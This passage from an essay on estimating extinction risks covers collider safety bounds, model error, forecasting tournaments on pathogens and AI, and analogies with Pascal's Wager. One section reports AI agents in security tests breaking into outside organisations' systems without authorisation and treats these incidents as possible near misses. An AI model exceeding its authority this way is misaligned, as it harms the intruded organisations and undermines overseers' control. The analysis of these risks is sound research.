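Another was that empty space itself might be unstable. A violent enough collision could then tip it into a different state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that theory alone could rule this out, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding with each other for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between heavy nuclei had taken place near enough,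 and long enough ago, to have destroyed us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If none of the natural collisions did any harm, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about

(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, which weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

These figures look reassuring, but they are subject to the anthropic shadow, because nobody would be here to count collisions if space had collapsed nearby. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected for it with a model of how fast planets form and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recount in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

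The committee spent most of its effort on strange matter. Ordinary matter is made of up and down quarks, and strange matter would contain strange quarks as well. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, and the collider produced a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, the lump could pull in nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth. Every step is doubtful. Nobody has found stable strange matter, and theory suggests that small lumps would fall apart and would have a positive charge, which would make them harmless.

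The evidence from nature here was the Moon, which has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron on its surface. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and might break up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Moon's surface is also rich in iron, not gold, and *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that if only gold hitting gold makes strangelets that survive, none of the bounds from the Moon hold.

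The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space, which would leave some strangelets drifting slowly. New stars would sweep them up, turn into strange matter and look like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance of a disaster in RHIC's ten years of operation had to be below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Critics replied that a strangelet might live long enough to do damage at RHIC but decay before it reached a star.

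Jaffe and colleagues admit that anyone can get around the bounds by making unusual enough assumptions. They add that getting around a bound doesn't make a strangelet more likely, and they base their case on theory.

### Kent's objections

Kent set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the bounds were good enough on their own. The table lists the bounds he discusses. Expected deaths are each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive, and the last column compares the yearly risk with the yearly chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth, about 1 in 100 million.

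| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths, at most | Compared with the asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon, mildest assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | 5,000 times lower |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | 5 times lower |
| The Moon, harsher assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 | 20 times higher |
| The Moon, harshest assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 100 times higher |

Kent thinks nobody should call a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth reassuring. In a population of 6 billion, that bound allows 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and his colleagues had said that their bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that period, so their bound is compatible with near-certain destruction.

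The first version of the committee's review made a similar mistake when it said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that the committee had considered how probable the Moon's survival would be if a disaster were *likely*. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon would have encountered about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered one on average, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. The committee dropped the remark after Kent complained.

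Some of the people involved at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive an impact, Kent puts the threshold at about 10⁻⁹ a year, which the supernova bound narrowly fails to meet. He isn't convinced by the test, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. British rules for radioactive waste suggest a much stricter limit. They allow a risk of about 1 in a million a year of killing some five people. For an experiment that could kill everyone alive, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

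He also insists that the bounds are not estimates. All of them are compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory implies. This matters a great deal for the estimability reply, because a physicist deciding whether to run an experiment needs an upper bound, but an advocate of spending against extinction needs a lower bound above zero, which cannot be derived from observing undamaged moons, however many there are.

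### Black holes at the LHC

By the time CERN was ready to start the LHC, black holes had become the main worry. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the machine could make tiny ones. Physicists assumed that these would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, until two of them suggested using accelerators to test whether Hawking's theory was right. Critics then asked what would happen if it was wrong.

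Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with arguments stacked behind one another, which Ord and colleagues summarise:

- Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay quickly.
- If they didn't decay, cosmic rays would have been making them all along. These could have been harmless to the Earth, while the LHC's were dangerous, only if black holes lose their electric charge quickly. A black hole that doesn't decay probably wouldn't do this either.
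- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or grow fast enough to have eaten white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are extremely dense stars that would trap black holes made by cosmic rays, and astronomers can see that they last far too long for this to be happening.

Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Like the report on igniting the atmosphere, theirs gives no probability.

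### When the argument itself might be wrong

A calculation that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives its probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord and colleagues call the catastrophe X and write A for the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things both happening is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

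P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Report's figure, P(X\|A) | Chance of a flaw, P(not A) | Risk if flawed, P(X\|not A) | Overall risk, P(X) |
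|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

If physicists proved the catastrophe impossible, as in the second row, the overall risk would hardly change. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and physical theory helps least in estimating these two numbers.

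As evidence of how often papers are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance of error overall. Experts make serious mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Its designers at Los Alamos had expected 4 to 8 megatons because they left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

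The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. It is roughly the risk someone would have assigned without hearing the argument. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the risk given a flaw were below 0.15%, and they think it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

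But a flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't mean danger. Kent's own paper gave one of the committee's bounds as twice its true value for twelve years, without affecting his conclusions. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument for RHIC, they found a tiny risk. Jaffe and colleagues said that defeating a bound doesn't make strangelets likelier, which in effect claims that the risk given a flaw is also tiny. Someone who agrees will put that risk at one in a million and get the third row of the table, while someone who disagrees will put it at one in a thousand and get the first, and neither has evidence that would persuade the other.

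The formula also applies to gods. Duncan kept a small positive probability for the gods he had argued against, because his argument might be mistaken. So an advocate who thinks a collider is dangerous only because physicists can make mistakes is in the same position as a bettor who believes in a god only because atheists can be wrong. Ord and colleagues say their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, but Munthe's *The Black Hole Challenge* uses the same kind of balancing as an objection to arguments from existential risk in general.

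Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a new AI model would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves very serious weight, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss comes close to Pascal's Wager.

### More than one argument

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that the whole case is flawed. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail with probability one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is the same one in a thousand, model error adds only one in a billion to the total risk. The case for the LHC's safety is stronger than any of its parts because the evidence from dense stars still holds if Hawking was wrong about black hole evaporation.

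Independence is hard to establish, though. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both arguments rest on the same mistake. Model error then adds about one in ten million to the estimated risk, a hundred times as much as if the arguments were independent, and a third argument with the same weakness wouldn't help. Kent points out that the RHIC bounds from the Moon and the stars depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave, so the bounds might be wrong if the theory is. Experiments that test those assumptions directly, as the Oak Ridge measurements did for nitrogen, are more useful than another calculation.

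Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that during the collider dispute colleagues strongly resisted the idea that a risk depends on the stakes as well as the probability. He now thinks the loss of future generations gives a truer measure of the stakes. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and very roughly 10¹³ lost lives if future people count. But he also worries about Pascal's mugging, a finite version of the Wager in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the decision. He says people need at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses that might have as large an expected impact before they let such calculations sway them.

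That list is sensible, but his own example shows how hard it is to satisfy. He thinks physics beyond quantum theory might make much more powerful computers possible, and would prefer humans to discover it before AI takes over the research. He gives a 4% chance that new kinds of measurement would allow such computers in theory, and a 1% chance that they would in the medium term. For new physical laws connected with consciousness, he gives 12% and 1%. He defends these numbers by pointing out that thoughtful physicists disagree about the foundations of quantum theory, and that scientists have usually been too confident in the theories of their day. He says that even credences a thousand times smaller, which would turn 1% into one in 100,000, would justify the research, unless the worry about Pascal's mugging means scaling down the impact very substantially. But a sceptic could still choose a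 lower number without contradicting anything he cites, because the 1% is one physicist's considered judgement, like many of the figures people quote for AI.

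## Engineered pathogens and AI: estimates from expert judgement

The available estimates of the chance that an engineered disease or an AI system will wipe out humanity come mostly from expert judgement. Neither has yet caused a global catastrophe, so researchers have no cases to count. Nobody has a theory of these risks comparable to the one behind a collider's safety case, parts of which physicists can test. For disease, experts can at least start from a short history of laboratory accidents and attacks.

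### Engineered pathogens

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the forecasts of nuclear extinction, also covered disease. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the historical record helped forecasters most with natural epidemics. From that record, teams most often put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, or 20% to 24% by 2100. But the median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts, because most forecasters thought modern medicine had made such epidemics less likely. So even with centuries of data, the superforecasters cut the historical figure to about a sixth and the experts to about a third.

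Forecasters disagreed about which past laboratory leaks and biological attacks to count. For leaks, some counted only confirmed cases, while others included suspected leaks and near misses. For attacks, most counted only those that met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most kinds of attack. The main exception was state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

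| Question | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 expected | 0.5 expected |
| Biological attacks killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 expected | 3.4 expected |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

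The two groups' estimates are within a factor of two of each other for leaks and smaller attacks, which have happened before, but differ by a factor of 100 for extinction. The final expert figure comes from only seven people. The organisers also kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction out of the tournament's discussions, in case forecasters spread dangerous ideas, so neither group had to defend its answers to the other.

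The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 1% chance of an engineered pathogen killing practically everyone by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for particular routes, or that they had in mind a route the tournament's questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. In either case, the 1% estimate is based very little on the record of leaks and attacks.

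### What forecasters and researchers say about AI

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives a median of 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. These figures are now dated, since the forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

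According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups to a shared answer. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion neither side materially moved the other, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when an embarrassing result is a long way off, than if everyone had been methodically sifting evidence about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI fit that explanation, since their forecasts were extreme for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

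People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Some of this correlation probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general, since the reliability of a missile warning system has little to do with how AI systems behave. Someone could still have good reasons for all three high estimates.

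The format of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, thought the effect on experts and superforecasters would have been smaller. That is plausible, but the public's two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters.

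Later surveys have produced higher numbers, for somewhat different questions.

| Respondents | Outcome in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |

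The 2023 and 2026 questions include disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. This is closer to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk than the tournament's question, and a broader outcome should get a higher probability. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many others who shared his view also declined, the median is too high.

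The figure of 25% comes from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security and agreed to share their answers, and it is the estimate for which who answered matters most. They may give high estimates because they have thought about the danger for years, but they may also have chosen this work because they already thought the danger was high. A survey on the existence of God at a theology conference would have the same problem, and nobody would treat its median as an independent estimate.

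The superforecasters' low figure partly reflects doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrived, and AGI would arrive by 2070 if it was going to matter, then

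P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070).

The superforecasters' answers then imply a probability of AGI by 2070 of 0.225 / 1, or about 22%. This estimate is rough, because it divides one median by another, but it is useful for updating their forecast. Someone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is 90% likely, and who otherwise trusts the superforecasters of 2022, should put the risk at 0.9%, four times the superforecasters' original answer. Someone who trusts the experts should put it at 5.4%. The experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', even if the two groups agreed about how fast AI will develop.

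### The objection that the numbers are guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI has the kind of justification a government needs. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

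Induction needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. An insurer, for example, can use the accidents of drivers in the same city. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no event has a perfectly correct reference class and that the difference between cases is "a matter of degree, not kind".

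They accept a deductive estimate for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, because size and frequency are physically related. The unknowns for AI are technological progress and government, which nobody can model in this way. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it only helps predict when such an AI could arrive, not whether people could control it.

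That leaves judgement, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold and accidentally kills everyone. They conclude that these hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. This seems slightly too harsh, since someone who knows how engineers build and deploy AI can at least reject some of the stories, although rejecting a few would not close the gap between 12% and 0.25%.

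Part of the objection is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to explain why, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 3% is a weak explanation. Many people would give the same reason for keeping theology out of legislation. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision-makers using the forecasts, and Pascal was advising individuals about their own lives. A donor could therefore accept their whole argument and still give money to AI safety based on a guess.

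Counting all future lives would also make preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time, which they find "reminiscent of Pascal's wager". Their deeper worry applies even if only people alive today count. A 1% chance of killing most of those billions would already justify drastic measures, so it matters a great deal whether the correct estimate is 1% or 0.01%.

One reader objected, in the comments on the essay, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their more careful recommendation, which avoids this problem, is that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader answered that the policies should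 also do good if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out a problem with r, the fraction of the risk that a programme would remove. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, and then how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already want the AI systems they sell to do what users ask. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe has to assume some amount of safety work, usually without saying how much, and the benefit of doing more depends on that assumption.

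### Price and the *Challenger* engineers

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that demanding better numbers sets the wrong standard. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven.

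Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned managers six months before the launch that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Thiokol's managers first agreed, but gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked engineers during the inquiry, they thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

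Price uses the *Challenger* case to answer the complaint that estimates of AI risk lack objective evidence. The shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. Price therefore concludes that the difference between the shuttle and AI is "one of degree".

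Price and his opponents agree on this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor also call it a matter of degree. They dispute whether the degree matters, and the example suggests that it does. The engineers knew which part was likely to fail, what conditions would make it fail, and what the weather would be in the morning. Price himself notes that they had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that is supposed to threaten humanity. Later flights also let people check the engineers' and managers' estimates, but nobody will be able to check an estimate of extinction by repeating the experiment. The shuttle flew 135 times and two flights were lost, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' rough figure was far more accurate than the managers'.

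The comparison does show that a rough expert judgement can be much more accurate than a precise official figure, and that demanding proof can put people in danger. Price thinks people who dismiss the risk from AI forget that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the possible damage grows. He was mainly criticising a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering without assembling comparable expertise on the other side.

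Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The two risks cover different periods, since a flight lasts a few hours and the development of AI will take decades. But even if the limit were a thousand times higher, at one in ten thousand, both medians from the tournament would exceed it.

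However, setting a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't help anyone find out whether the risk clears it. A preacher could tell Price that hell is worse than extinction, so the bar for taking hell seriously should be even lower. Price considers a similar objection, Pascal's mugging, and replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny and that people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The first reply doesn't help if the complaint is that the estimates are guesses. The appeal to expertise is more promising, because AI researchers have built working systems, while preachers have no comparable experience with an afterlife. But knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

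Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks that anyone who would set the risk aside must show that it is extremely small, because wrongly ignoring it would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates, because the restrictions themselves do harm. Both positions have respectable precedents. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, and courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones.

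Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because they have different decisions in mind. Price asks journals and governments to take the danger seriously and manage it alongside more immediate ones, which would require giving up little. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose stopping AI development, which would mean giving up a great deal. By expected value, a precaution that requires giving up little is worth taking at a much lower probability of disaster, so a guessed probability of 1% might justify paying for research without justifying a ban.

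### What forecasters' records can show

Tournament organisers can test forecasters on questions that resolve soon and see whether the accurate ones take a particular view of extinction. Even before the tournament began, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who discovered superforecasters, warned with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

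By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
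| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though still not well. The four mistakes are related, since anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines actually did, and hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

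Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted the forecasts at all to prefer the superforecasters', because superforecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research. These results weaken that advice, and on AI they support preferring the experts. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

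Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to views about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. So knowing who has been right so far can't settle whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth.

A forecaster who thought AGI unlikely to arrive this century, and who gave a 2.3% chance to the mathematics olympiad result that came in July 2025, has a good reason to raise P(AGI by 2070). The same forecaster has learned much less about the probability of extinction given AGI. The result shows that AI systems are more capable than people expected, but not whether such systems will be hard to control, or whether losing control of them would kill everyone. It also isn't evidence for or against the argument, made by some sceptics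 in the tournament's discussions, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that track records can't expose people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a chance of one in a million. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. On that question, the exaggeration is at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.0001 to the expected score. Luck on the other 99 questions affects the scores far more, and Narayanan and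 Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show who is better.

This is right about ordinary track records, which contain mostly ordinary questions, but someone could design a test for this fault. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three of them should happen, and the probability that none do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Testing a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 the same way would take about 30,000 questions, too many for any tournament. The questions would also have to be about something other than extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at answering them would carry over to forecasting extinction. They compare relying on that skill to trusting a good election forecaster who predicts that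 aliens will land within a year.

They also think scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to report higher estimates. Suppose someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The usual rules reward reporting the average, 0.505%, which is about fifty times the lower figure but only about half the higher one. That average is the right number for an expected-value calculation. But a reader who sees only 0.505% can't tell that the forecaster was torn between two figures a hundred times apart, and may mistake it for a finding.

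### Whether intrusions by AI agents are near misses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation. These incidents make one step towards a catastrophe less speculative. Developers now have examples of AI systems going beyond the limits set for them and affecting the outside world, which a sceptic in 2022 could doubt would ever happen.

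Near misses help researchers estimate the risk of nuclear war because they know what else would have had to happen for war to start. Barrett and colleagues could assign a probability to each step from a false alarm to a launch, even if the last one was mostly guesswork. For AI, there is no agreed list of the steps between breaking into a company's computers and killing eight billion people, so nobody can say how many steps away from a catastrophe the incidents of 2026 were. Those incidents also happened during tests of the agents' ability to attack computers, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often agents will break into systems while doing ordinary work.

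They could still become the start of a base rate. If developers published how many times they ran their agents and how often the agents exceeded their authority, researchers could track the rate across generations of AI, much as biologists could track laboratory leaks if laboratories reported them reliably. If the rate rose as systems became more capable, that would be evidence against the view that ordinary product testing will solve the problem, while a falling rate would support it. The rate would cover only the first part of the route to extinction, but estimates of the risk from AI have so far had no observed frequencies to draw on.

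### Which tests the estimates pass

Estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens or AI are not based on a model that has passed tests, or on observed frequencies, as estimates for laboratory leaks and small biological attacks partly are. Some of the people who made the extinction estimates have good records on short-run questions, but those records are no reason to prefer one extinction estimate to another.

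The remaining test is coherence, which the median superforecaster's answers about AI pass. The probabilities are higher when the question assumes AGI, and higher again over a longer period. But Franklin's probabilities for religions were coherent too, so coherence can't distinguish estimates of AI risk from probabilities assigned to gods. Rowe and Beard rank pooled judgements, such as the tournament medians, above one expert's opinion. The pooling didn't work as intended, however, since the groups ended about as far apart as they had started.

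An estimate can be poor and still be good enough for a particular decision. Suppose a programme of AI safety research would remove 1% of the risk and costs as much as saving 10,000 lives by other means. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it breaks even at

p = 10,000 / (0.01 × 8,000,000,000) = 0.000125,

or about 1 in 8,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is thirty times higher, so the programme looks worthwhile even to a group that thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. They seem to have reasoned in a similar way themselves. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among projects to reduce existential risks, Hadshar reports, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, despite being eight times apart on the probability. But the example assumes that the programme removes 1% of the risk, and there is even less evidence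 for that than for the probability.

If future generations count, the break-even probability falls to about one in a hundred million, as in the earlier example, and almost every published estimate is higher. The advocate then needs evidence that the true probability is not even lower. When a superforecaster's answer was indistinguishable from zero on a graph, the true figure might be one in a hundred thousand, which would justify the programme's cost, or one in a trillion, which would not. Rapid progress in AI and AI agents that break into computers are evidence against the lowest figures, and nobody has comparable evidence for Cargile's gods. This evidence supports the claims that very capable AI is coming and that it may not stay within its limits. The advocate has only arguments for the remaining claim, that such an AI would kill everyone or permanently take control from the survivors.

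## Whether rival catastrophe hypotheses cancel out as rival gods do

A good estimate of the chance that nuclear war or AI will cause extinction doesn't settle what to do about it. If the prize is large but finite, Pascal's bettor has to compare a god with its opposite, and Munthe thinks people who want to prevent extinction face a similar comparison. If he is right, the many-gods objection counts against both the wager and the existential risk argument, and estimating the risks doesn't answer it.

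### Innumerable catastrophes and remedies

Munthe wrote on Philosophical Comment that there are innumerable merely possible existential risks, and innumerable merely possible technologies that might prevent each of them. Nobody can bet substantially on them all, and a budget spread that thinly would achieve nothing. He later argued in *The Black Hole Challenge* that the existential risk argument supports either nothing in particular or spending everything on the first catastrophe that comes to mind. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts the second option should also walk into the first church on the street and stay there praying.

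On Debunking Denialism, Karlsson uses one of Häggström's own thought experiments about a German with a doomsday weapon to show how easily people can invent such scenarios.

Neil Manson had raised this difficulty much earlier, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He discussed a Catastrophe Principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is reason enough to adopt a remedy. According to a student's notes on Pascal's Wager, he compared this principle with the Wager. In both decision tables, doing nothing risks an overwhelming loss, while the losses from acting are ordinary and finite. The many-gods objection then works against both. Suppose a government bans a pesticide because it might kill every pollinator and bring down civilisation. Somebody can reply that the ban might cause a famine, which might lead to a nuclear war that ends civilisation.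 The principle then requires the government both to ban the pesticide and not to ban it.

Munthe's point about scarce money and Manson's about harmful remedies need different answers. A government may have more good precautions than it can afford, or it may not know whether a particular precaution does more good than harm.

### Choosing among many risks

Munthe observes on Philosophical Comment that a god may forbid its worshippers to serve any other. Precautions against different catastrophes don't exclude each other in this way. A government that tracks asteroids can still vaccinate people, and the two programmes compete only for money, as most public programmes do.

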